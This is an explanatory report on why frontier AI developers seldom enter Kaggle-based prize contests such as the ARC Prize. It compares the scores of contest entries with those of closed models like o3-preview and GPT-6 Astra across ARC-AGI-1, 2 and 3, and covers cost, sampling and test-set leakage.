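# Why frontier AI developers rarely enter prize competitions, and what prize results say about frontier capability

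## What prize contests require and what counts as a gap

In an AI prize contest, an organiser sets a problem, keeps the test questions hidden and pays the teams whose programs score best on them. The best-known contests of 2024 to 2026 used visual puzzles and olympiad mathematics. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic almost never enter. Their best models are among the strongest in the world and mostly closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the developer's own service, or not at all. Their results appear instead on separate leaderboards, in private tests arranged with organisers, or in medal scores that the companies announce after a human olympiad. How well a winning score reflects the best AI of its day therefore depends a good deal on the contest's rules.

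### How a Kaggle contest runs

The ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize both run on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions that was founded in 2010 and bought by Google in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025, *Kaggle Chronicles*). In Kaggle's older format, entrants download the test questions, answer them with a program on their own computers and upload the answers. The big AI prizes use a stricter format called a code competition. Entrants upload a notebook, which is a document of runnable code, with any model weights attached, and Kaggle runs it on its own machines.

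Kaggle runs each entrant's program twice, according to the 2026 entrant guide from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that holds a yearly contest in abstract reasoning. The first run only checks that the code works. The second starts when the entrant presses the submit button, and it scores the program on problems the entrant never sees. Internet access is off during both runs.

Gibboni's *A peek inside DrivenData's code execution competitions* gives the reasons for a similar set-up on another platform. A program with a network connection could email the test data to its author. If the test set is small and downloadable, an entrant can cheat by labeling it by hand. Giving every entrant the same hardware helps those who cannot rent a cluster for a week, and a sponsor may want only a solution that runs within set time and memory limits.

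Kaggle also splits the hidden problems in two. The public leaderboard shows scores on one part while the contest is open, and the private leaderboard, computed on the other part after the deadline, decides the prizes. Entrants get a limited number of submissions a day and, as Packt's handbook for competitors explains, two of their submissions overall go forward to the private ranking. The split exists because every reported score reveals a little about the hidden problems, so a team that keeps whichever variant scored higher gradually fits its program to problems it hasn't seen. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 organisers had reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private ARC tasks.

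It is less clear how much harm this does. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Kaggle staff, cites earlier work in which public rankings predicted private ones remarkably well. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that OpenAI built from past Kaggle competitions, uses private leaderboards because some submissions had overfitted the public ones. The size of the test probably matters, since one lucky solution on a 100-task test is worth a full percentage point.

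### The ARC Prize rules as a specimen

The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The 2026 contest had a track for these static puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), another for small video games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3), and a prize for papers. ARC Prize's general rules forbid internet access during evaluation, so entries cannot call GPT, Claude, Gemini or any other model that runs on its developer's servers.

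Entrants must also publish everything they wrote themselves under a licence such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anybody reuse it without conditions. Any component they borrowed must at least carry an open-source licence that permits sharing. Since 2025, ARC Prize has required teams to publish before they receive their official private score, which stops a team from seeing its placing and then deciding to keep its method secret. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* adds that a team in line for a prize is disqualified if it does not publish.

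So a team can appear on the first leaderboard but not the second either because its program did worse on fresh problems or because the team would not release its code. Giotto.ai led the 2025 standings at one point with 27.08%, according to ARC Prize's page of high scores. It is missing from the five prizewinners ARC Prize later listed, whose best score was 24.0%. The two rankings alone do not show which reason applied.

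Prize contests can also limit hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran on four L4 graphics cards for up to twelve hours. It was built around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its 176 billion trained parameters. At the usual sixteen bits each, the parameters would fill about 350 gigabytes of memory, but four L4s have only 96 in total. To make the model fit, Frieder removed parts of the network, stored much of the remainder at three bits per parameter, and then trained the compressed version to recover what it had lost. ARC Prize valued the 2025 computing allowance, on the same type of machine, at about $50.

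A contest-legal entry is a system that meets all of these conditions. To compete with its best model, a frontier developer would have to shrink it to fit the contest machine, hand it to Kaggle and then give it away. These rules alone make entering unattractive, though they don't fully explain why developers decline.

Other organisers set different terms. DrivenData required winners of one challenge to release their work under the MIT License. When NotAlphaGo asked the platform AIcrowd about this in *Could you clarify whether code release is required for this competition?*, an organiser replied that winners had to show their code to staff for checking but did not have to release it publicly. Such a rule would remove one obstacle for a closed developer, but not the others.

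### Contests, olympiads and leaderboards

An open prize contest is one that anyone may enter and whose winners must publish. News reports often present its results alongside scores from two quite different kinds of event.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students, and AI systems are not contestants in it. A developer can run its model on the same problems, using hardware it chooses, and report how many points the answers earned or would have earned. The result is unofficial even if qualified people marked the answers. The developer does not have to publish the model or disclose a poor result.

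Evaluators' leaderboards are separate from prize contests. ARC Prize runs both, and its 2025 competition page states that the open leaderboard "is not part of the prize competition". For the leaderboard, ARC Prize staff test closed models over the internet. Its testing policy reserves a separate "semi-private" set of tasks for these tests and requires developers to retain none of the data. The fully private set, which decides the prizes, is never sent to a developer's servers. The policy also covers unreleased models, with results due within 30 days of release. It caps the cost of a run at $10,000, about 200 times the contest's 2025 allowance, but the cap has not always been kept. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of testing that model in September 2026 as $26,000.

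Sculley and colleagues would treat the semi-private set as compromised, because their rule of thumb is that test data counts as leaked once anyone sends it over a network to a model. ARC Prize admits that some leakage is possible, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. A closed model runs on its developer's machines, so an organiser can test it only by sending the questions there. A contest that refuses to do so protects its questions but excludes the strongest systems.

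*MLE-bench* falls between the categories. OpenAI gave AI agents old Kaggle competitions and awarded medals based on where their submissions would have placed on the final private leaderboards. This compares the agents directly with human teams, but those teams competed before there were years of public discussion of the problem to learn from. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets.

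### Which gap

*Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the contest rules test how good open-source developers are at making AI, not whether any AI can solve the puzzles. A commenter replied that closed models had a separate leaderboard, but wondered whether anyone would bother with it when there was no money to win. Yet by the end of 2025, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC scores alongside their own models. The objection still applies to the prize ranking.

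"The gap" between prize winners and the frontier can mean the difference between any two of three kinds of system, though people speak of it as one quantity. The first is an entry that follows the contest rules, which is the most restricted of the three but doesn't always score lowest. The second is a publicly available closed model, which anyone with an account can pay to use. The third is an internal model, which a developer has built and tested but not released.

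Outsiders can measure the distance from a contest-legal entry to a public closed model if somebody runs both on the same problems. A hospital or a ministry can use the result to see what it gives up by running AI on its own computers. Only the developer can measure how far a public model lags behind an internal one, and others learn the answer when the developer chooses to publish it. The distance from the contest-legal entry to the internal model matters most for judging what a prize result shows about the frontier, and it is the hardest to observe. Strictly, the capability gap is the difference between the best contest-legal score and the best score that any existing AI system could reach on the same problems, though nobody may have tried to reach that higher score.

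Whether a contest winner outscores a frontier model can depend on how the model is tested. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the organiser's standard test and 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

### Where a score difference comes from

Part of any difference comes from the underlying model. Tufa Labs, which won a mid-season prize in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, told ARC Prize that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images, and that hand-made tools had made its results worse. But the software around a model, usually called its harness, can matter as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that gain with the model itself unchanged. One setting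 preserved the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories so that they still fit in its context window.

Compute per problem is easier to measure. In December 2025 the winning contest entry cost $0.20 a task. The best closed model on ARC Prize's own leaderboard cost $2.20, and the best system that wrapped extra steps around a closed model cost $30, or 150 times as much as the contest winner. Some of the closed systems' apparent advantage in such a comparison comes from spending more on each task.

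Much of that money goes on repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model always solves five of ten problems, solves four half the time, and never solves the last. With one attempt at each problem, its expected score is 5 + 4 × 0.5 = 7, so its pass@1 is 70%. With two independent attempts, both fail on an uncertain problem a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 5 + 4 × 0.75 = 8 and pass@2 is 80%. Four attempts raise the figure to 87.5%, and more attempts can't raise it above 90%. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

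Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, whether or not the system can identify which one. In a contest, the program has to choose which answers to submit without an answer key. It can choose the answer that its attempts produce most often, which works well when the wrong answers vary but fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. The ARC-AGI-2 contest accepts exactly two answers for each test grid and counts the grid as solved if either is right. The published score is therefore a kind of pass@2, although the program may have produced hundreds of candidates to choose those two from.

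Selection can also use information that a contestant lacks. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues openly report that they ran closed models on the public games, used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. This method requires a score for each game before the final answer is submitted, and contestants don't get those scores for a contest's hidden games.

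Specialisation, by contrast, favours the contestants. A closed model has to write letters and debug software as well as solve puzzles, while a contest entry can be built for one puzzle format. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, but it is very little evidence of what such a small model could do on other tasks.

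Scores reported for the same benchmark may also come from different problems. ARC Prize warns that its public ARC-AGI-3 games are harder than the semi-private ones, so a system should score higher on the semi-private set. But Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private set. Since the organiser's expectation can be wrong for a leading model, readers are unlikely to be able to correct for the difference by eye.

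Dates now matter more than they once did when comparing contest entries with closed models. The best verified score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July, and by early September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%. Anyone who compared an autumn contest entry with a closed model from the summer would have badly underestimated the frontier.

### Who does enter

Many people enter prize contests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organiser's technical report, counts 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries for that year, and Faisal gives 8,466 teams across the two Kaggle tracks of 2026. Kaggle grew up as a place to learn data science, and students have always used it. Independent researchers enter as well. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes how Case and Danger scored 31.53% by combining the previous year's winning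 entry with their own program, which uses no neural network. Entrants also include Tufa Labs, a small research company. The 2025 winners, NVARC, included Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, who belong to a team of Kaggle specialists at NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips AI runs on.

Industry takes part in these contests, but the developers of closed frontier models do not, although entrants use open-weight models that some of them have released. The template that ARC Prize offered to ARC-AGI-3 entrants in 2026 came with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The teams that took second and third place in the first mid-season prize built on that template but replaced OpenAI's model with Google's open-weight Gemma.

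## OpenAI's o3 and the ARC Prize of 2024

In December 2024, weeks after the ARC Prize contest had closed with its grand prize unclaimed, OpenAI announced a score above the 85% that the prize required. The score came from o3-preview, a model that OpenAI had not released and never entered in the contest. The contest's winners had scored far lower, but how far they were behind the frontier depends on which scores one compares and how much weight one gives to cost.

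### The puzzles

The contest used ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC puzzles, which Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A task has 3.3 example pairs on average, and the solver must apply the rule behind them to a further input grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* illustrates this with a toy task on grids of four cells, where 0 is the background and the other digits stand for colours:

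| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The single coloured cell fills the whole grid, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. None of the examples contains colour 8 or has its coloured cell at the bottom right, so copying an earlier answer won't work.

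Real tasks have larger grids and less obvious rules. One example, printed as numbers in geometor's *003 • History*, is a seven-by-seven grid containing two L-shaped pieces of three cells each. The solver must add a cell of a new colour at the missing corner of each piece. Every cell in the answer must be correct, so getting 48 of the 49 right earns no credit.

Anyone can download 400 training tasks and 400 evaluation tasks, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*. Another 100 private tasks decided the contests, and in mid-2024 the organisers added a semi-private set of 100 tasks. Chollet's paper assumes that neither the system nor its developer knows anything about the evaluation tasks in advance, since a developer who did could write their rules into the program.

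### The contest and its missing top score

Kaggle hosted the first ARC contest in 2020. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's third version, reports that 913 teams competed for $20,000 and that the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. In 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million. The grand prize, which required a score of 85% on the private tasks, drew most of the attention.

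Each entry had twelve hours to attempt all 100 tasks, or about seven minutes a task, on one P100, a graphics card NVIDIA released in 2016. ARC Prize set these limits deliberately. Its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* argues that with a data centre one could solve the puzzles by brute force, trying program after program until one fitted the examples, and that this wouldn't be very expensive.

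The contest drew 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries. A team called the ARChitects won the $25,000 first prize with a score of 53.5%, while the runner-up scored 40%. Its entry relied on test-time training, the technique behind most of that year's progress. Before answering a task, the program makes altered copies of the task's example pairs, such as by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly trains the model on them. The adjusted model then predicts the missing grid. Contestants can do this with an open-weight model but generally not with a closed one, because it requires access to the model's parameters.

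Another team, MindsAI, scored higher than the ARChitects, reaching 55.5% on the same private tasks, but it chose not to publish its solution, so ARC Prize (2024) ruled it ineligible. Its lead was two points on 100 tasks. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about five points here, so the lead is weak evidence that MindsAI had the better method. But the case shows that the publication rule can remove the top score from a prize list even when no frontier developer is involved.

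The organisers knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their plans to work on ARC, and they conceded that paying teams to open-source their work was "not quite compatible" with such companies. A startup can easily value its method at more than $25,000. *ARC Prize 2025* records that MindsAI did publish the following year, when it took third place.

### A second leaderboard without prizes

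The organisers foresaw that people would want to know how GPT-4o or Claude did on the same kind of puzzle, so during the contest they opened a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, which allowed internet access and closed models but had no prizes. A team could spend up to $10,000 running its system, and ARC Prize would refund up to $2,500 of that after confirming a new high score. The organisers expected any breakthrough there to reach the main contest quickly.

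For most of 2024, the extra freedom made surprisingly little difference. On 18 December, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) ranked Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, first with 53.6% on the semi-private tasks. Berman's system had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 small Python programs per task, ran them on the example pairs, kept those that worked best and asked the model for variations on them. Claude scored 14% on its own. By ARC Prize's estimate, the second leaderboard allowed a thousand times the contest's compute budget, but its best score only matched the contest winner's.

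That day, there was no gap between the prize contest's results and the best verified result using closed models, but two days later there was a large one.

### 20 December 2024

OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test o3-preview and to present the results on the last of twelve days of product announcements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the organisers ran the model on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. OpenAI directed them to use two settings, which differed in how many samples the system drew for each task.

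| Setting | Samples | Semi-private score | Public score | Tokens per semi-private task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | 335,000 |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 57 million |

According to ARC Prize, the larger run used roughly 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. Nearly all of the difference came from the number of samples, which rose about 171-fold, from 6 to 1,024, while the average sample stayed at some 56,000 tokens. The extra compute raised the score on the semi-private tasks by about 12 points.

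It was unclear to outsiders how the system turned its samples into answers. Chollet, who wrote the post, offered what he labelled as speculation that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, with some kind of evaluator model guiding the search.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. The set is meant for training, though some readers counted this against the result. Contestants had trained their systems far more heavily. A joint team from MIT and Cornell, second on ARC-AGI-Pub before o3, had trained its model on 400,000 synthetic ARC tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the ARC training and couldn't tell how much it had helped, so the score is not clear evidence of general ability.

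### What the runs cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of some other OpenAI model. It has changed the model twice. The token counts have stayed the same throughout, which makes it possible to work out the price behind each estimate:

| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Lower compute, per task | Higher compute, per task |
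|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The first price is derived from the $6,677 that Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted for the lower-compute run on the public tasks. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gives the early figure of $3,400 for the higher setting. In March 2025 ARC Prize began pricing o3 at the rates for o1-pro, a much more expensive model, and news outlets reported that o3 cost ten times as much as people had thought. In December 2025 it switched to the rates for o3-pro, which removed most of the increase. Press accounts from the spring of 2025 still give the $30,000 figure.

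Whether the 75.7% score was within the rules also depended on the price used, because the second leaderboard had a $10,000 limit. The lower-compute run on the semi-private tasks would have cost about $20,000 at the March price but $2,680 at the December price. The higher-compute run is far over the limit at all three prices, and would cost $456,000 at the latest one. These costs are hypothetical retail prices, not what OpenAI spent. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task.

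### Why o3 could not win

OpenAI announced o3-preview on 20 December, after the contest had ended, but the model would have been ineligible anyway. It was a closed model running on OpenAI's servers, which broke the contest's rules on internet access and publication, and it used far more computing power than a single P100 could supply. Its 87.5% score was also on the semi-private tasks, whereas the grand prize required 85% on the private ones.

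ARC Prize recorded the lower-compute score as first place on ARC-AGI-Pub and left the higher-compute score unranked because of its cost. Its results page for the year (ARC Prize, 2024) lists o3 above Berman with the note "coming soon", and o3 is the only system in that ranking without a link to code. The organisers promised to keep the grand prize open until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%.

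### The o3 that customers got

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model from December. ARC Prize tested it within a week. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. ARC Prize refused to rank that run because the model tended to return answers to the easier tasks first.

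ARC Prize lists several reasons for the drop from 75.7%. The released o3 was a different model that could also take in images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It had less computing power for each question. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, although its training data probably included some of them from the web. Nobody outside the company can say how much each change contributed.

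In the spring of 2025, the version of o3 available to paying customers could score 53%, almost exactly what the ARChitects had scored to win the contest using a single old graphics card. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* concluded that readers should treat results from unreleased models with caution. That is sound advice for buyers, but the December result remains valid because ARC Prize ran the test itself and the stronger system did exist.

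### Thirty points or a bigger budget

When ARC Prize announced the contest winners in December, it drew a conclusion about AI as a whole. It wrote that the benchmark had survived five months of scrutiny with a $1 million prize pool, which was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI* had already warned against this inference. Later in December, OpenAI presented its 87.5% score. In fairness to the organisers, o3-preview may not have been ready while the contest was running, and outsiders cannot check.

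On this reading, the contest understated the ability of the best existing AI by 34 points, or by 32 if MindsAI is counted. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, and ARC Prize cautions that its sets are not equally hard. But the 2020 winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks and 17% of the semi-private ones, so the semi-private set does not look easier. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, since the standard error of the difference is about six points.

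Cost is a more serious objection. If ARC-AGI-Pub's $10,000 budget was a thousand times the contest's, a contest run cost about $10, or ten cents a task. o3-preview cost about 260 times as much per task at its lower setting and about 45,000 times as much at its higher one. With ratios this large, the difference in scores could reflect spending as much as ability. Spending clearly explains part of the gap, since o3-preview gained its last 12 points from extra samples alone.

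The other 22 points are harder to attribute to spending. Under the same $10,000 limit and on the same 100 tasks, Berman scored 53.6% with one of the best models then on sale, while o3-preview scored 75.7%. This is the fairest comparison available, although o3's ARC training and uncertain price both weaken it. Chollet thought that no amount of extra computing would have raised GPT-4 to o3-preview's score.

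The prize ranking also understated the contestants' ability because it scored each team alone. ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of the low-compute Kaggle entries could reach 81% on the private tasks, above the lower of o3-preview's scores. That figure may overstate their ability. If it counts every task that at least one entry solved, it has the same weakness as pass@k. Still, open methods had come closer to solving the benchmark than the 53.5% score suggests.

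It has become harder to dismiss o3's result as a matter of spending. In December 2025 ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a task, which it called an efficiency gain of about 390 times in a year, as Willison reported. Matching the score from o3-preview's higher setting now costs less than half of what its lower setting did. That efficiency wasn't available in December 2024, when paying a person $5 a task was much better value. But the 87.5% score still showed what AI could do that month if price didn't matter.

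The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) described ARC-AGI-1 as effectively saturated by November 2025, and attributed part of the progress to labs tuning their systems to ARC's logic. By then even cheap systems did fairly well. The startup Poetiq reported scoring more than 40% for less than a cent per task with a system built on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, apparently on the easier public tasks. ARC Prize had already moved its 2025 contest to a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the released version of o3 scored below 3%.

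## The ARC Prize of 2025 and 2026

The second ARC Prize used ARC-AGI-2 and closed on 3 November 2025. The winner, NVARC, solved only 24% of the private tasks, but that was probably more than any closed model on sale that day could solve without extra software. Its lead over those models lasted a few weeks. In 2026 the best contest entry reached 91% on the same benchmark. By then ARC Prize had added a benchmark of small video games, on which a specialised program had again done well before general models could.

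ARC-AGI-2 keeps the coloured grids of the first set but uses more complex rules. It has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. One of these, the semi-private set, is used to test closed models and to produce the rankings that entrants see during the contest.

ARC Prize kept a task in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two members of the public had solved it, so it can say that people solve the whole benchmark, even if no one person did. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that nine or ten people attempted each task on average. It also cites a study of ARC-AGI-1 in which crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks, although nearly every task was solved by at least one worker in ten. A typical person would presumably fall well short of 100% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 too.

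### How NVARC won

NVARC came first with 24.03%. The ARChitects, who won in 2024, scored 16.53%, MindsAI scored 12.64%, and the fifth-prize entry scored 6.53%.

The team started from the ARChitects' 2024 method and put much of its effort into training data. It generated artificial puzzles in the ARC format and, according to NVIDIA, fine-tuned a model of about 4 billion parameters. The team did this work before the contest run, so the contest's hardware limits didn't apply. On the contest machine, the program used test-time training, as the ARChitects had.

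NVARC combined this model with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of 7 million parameters for which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won first prize for papers that year. The network starts with a rough answer and improves it in up to 16 steps. In each step it updates an internal working state several times, then uses that state to revise the answer. A network this small can't hold a conversation, but the puzzles don't require that ability. On its own it scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than the released version of o3, though the two may not have been tested on the same tasks.

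The entry cost $0.20 a task, roughly what one gets by spreading the $50 computing allowance over all 240 hidden tasks.

Accounts of the winning score differ. NVIDIA called 24.03% a public-leaderboard score, while ARC Prize lists it as the private one. IntuitionLabs gives NVARC 27.64%, which is probably its public score. A drop from 27.64% to 24.03% would be unremarkable, since the standard error at this level is about four points on 120 tasks. Guillermo Barbadillo's score fell further, from 11.94% in one version of the *ARC Prize 2025* standings to a final 6.53%.

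### Closed models on closing day and after

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released later that November, is the closed model nearest in time. IntuitionLabs, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that it scored 17.6%, so the best general models on 3 November were probably in the same range. NVARC would then have led by about six points. This is only weak evidence of a lead, because the task sets differ and the standard error of the difference is about five points.

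If 27.64% is the right figure for NVARC's public score, that score is a better comparison because it comes from the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to test closed models. It would put NVARC ten points ahead. But the team could submit repeatedly and watch that score, which tends to inflate it. Given both figures, NVARC was probably ahead on closing day.

NVARC's lead was over models working alone. A refinement system calls a model many times, checks each proposed solution against the example pairs, and sends the failures back for another try. Jeremy Berman, who had topped the unpaid leaderboard in 2024 until o3 arrived, entered a system of this kind for the 2025 paper prize and claimed a state-of-the-art result on ARC-AGI in his paper's title. A refinement system built around a closed model may therefore have been ahead of NVARC even on closing day.

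By 5 December, when ARC Prize announced the winners, closed models were clearly ahead:

| When | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | NVARC, contest entry | 24.03% (private tasks) | $0.20 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | – |
| By 5 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| By 5 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| By 5 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement | 54% | about $30 |
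| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | – |
| 2026 contest | Fields Model, contest entry | 91.25% (private tasks) | – |

When NVIDIA announced the win, it said its small model had beaten far larger and more expensive ones. That was probably true at the deadline, but Opus 4.5 was nearly 14 points ahead by the time of the announcement.

Poetiq's software added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score and multiplied the cost by 38. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Opus 4.5 at about $60 a task. NVARC's whole run cost about $50, so a contestant with the same budget could not have finished one task that way, even if the rules had allowed internet access.

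ARC Prize also questioned what the closed models' scores meant. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower and more expensive version of Gemini, the organisers noticed that its written reasoning matched numbers to the right ARC colours, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6, even though their prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that the model had learned much from ARC data and that this was inflating scores on both static benchmarks by an unknown amount. They could not tell whether developers had intended this.

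Familiarity with the format does not necessarily mean that any hidden answers leaked, because a model may still have to work out each new rule. Contestants also practise the format deliberately, so this familiarity weakens the closed scores as evidence of general reasoning more than it weakens the comparison with NVARC.

### How ARC Prize tests closed models

ARC Prize labels the scores it checks itself "ARC Prize Verified". Under its testing policy, staff write a configuration file that fixes the model's name, reasoning level and token limit, and then run the model once. On the static puzzles, the model receives a task and returns a grid. It gets no tools by default, and staff keep web search off because a search query could leak a hidden task. Contest entries can write and run code until their allotted hours run out, so closed models are at a disadvantage in this respect.

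ARC Prize chooses which models to test. A commercial service qualifies only if its provider takes in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a model with many paying customers can't be tuned too narrowly to one benchmark. Some tasks may leak over time despite the ban on retaining test data, so ARC Prize looks for signs of leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks.

ARC Prize keeps closed models off the private set for the same reason. Only a few trusted parties have access to the set, and testing closed models over the internet would add every company whose servers received the tasks. A leak of semi-private tasks makes a leaderboard less reliable, while a leak from the private set could let someone win several hundred thousand dollars in prize money.

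AI labs are among ARC Prize's donors. Under ARC Prize's policy, sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and no influence over what the staff test, and staff with a financial interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about it. An academic panel reviews the methods but not each result. Outsiders have to trust ARC Prize on some of this, though the benchmarking code is public.

The policy's 30-day deadline for publishing a score starts only when the developer releases the model, so there is no deadline for internal models that are never released.

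### Games without instructions

On 25 March 2026 the organisers released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of hundreds of turn-based games made by human designers. At each turn the program receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of the moves it can make. It has to work out what the moves do, which shapes are objects and what counts as winning.

One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize watched GPT-6 Astra play it using a code sandbox. Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze. When it met the guards, it added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. It used another script to check its predictions against the screen.

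A program's score depends on both completing levels and how many actions it takes. About 500 members of the public played the games, and ARC Prize set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A program scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100% and the score of frontier AI as 0.26%. The human score is a reference line, since the baseline is a median and about half of the people who completed a level took at least that many actions.

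Zeng and colleagues put the best verified score at launch at 0.51% rather than 0.26%, but both figures are close to zero. A specialised agent called Stochastic Goose had won an earlier preview contest with 12.58%. The preview used different games, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a program built for such games could make progress when general models hardly could.

General models improved little over the next two months. In May, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The organisers traced the failures to three recurring kinds of mistake, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

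On 30 June the contest reached its first milestone, with $37,500 in prizes. The winning program, The Duck by Tufa Labs, used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. The Duck treated each game as a programming problem. The model wrote Python in a live session, made a move, checked what had changed and wrote more code. It could view the board as a picture or text, or zoom in on a region. When its context window filled up, the software deleted the oldest messages so that play could continue.

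The two runners-up, which had replaced GPT-OSS-120B with Gemma in ARC Prize's template, took a simpler approach. They showed the model pictures of recent turns and asked it for its next action. Reki, in second place, let the model plan up to four actions at a time and updated a running summary about every ten steps. Hand-written rules steered exploratory clicks towards small, rare-coloured shapes that looked like buttons, and stopped the program from clicking on a kind of object that never responded. The third-place entry could generate and compare several candidate moves, but its best run had this switched off. ARC Prize announced the placings without scores, so they don't show whether these programs were ahead of closed models, or by how much.

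### Why specialised programs could lead

ARC Prize officially tested closed models with a standard harness that is the same for every company and gives them very little help. It carries forward only the notes a model writes, so any other reasoning behind a move is lost before the next one. This is a serious handicap in a game whose rules take dozens of moves to discover, but contestants could design their systems to avoid it.

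OpenAI made this complaint in July about GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics but scored 7.78% on the semi-private games. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's two memory settings switched on.

Contestants can also practice far more on hidden problems, because they can revise a program after seeing its public score. ARC Prize tells AI companies that its tests are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. A contest team may also spend months working only on ARC-AGI-3, which is one of many benchmarks for a general model.

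On 3 September, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.78% in July with the same standard harness, so most of the improvement must have come from the model rather than the harness.

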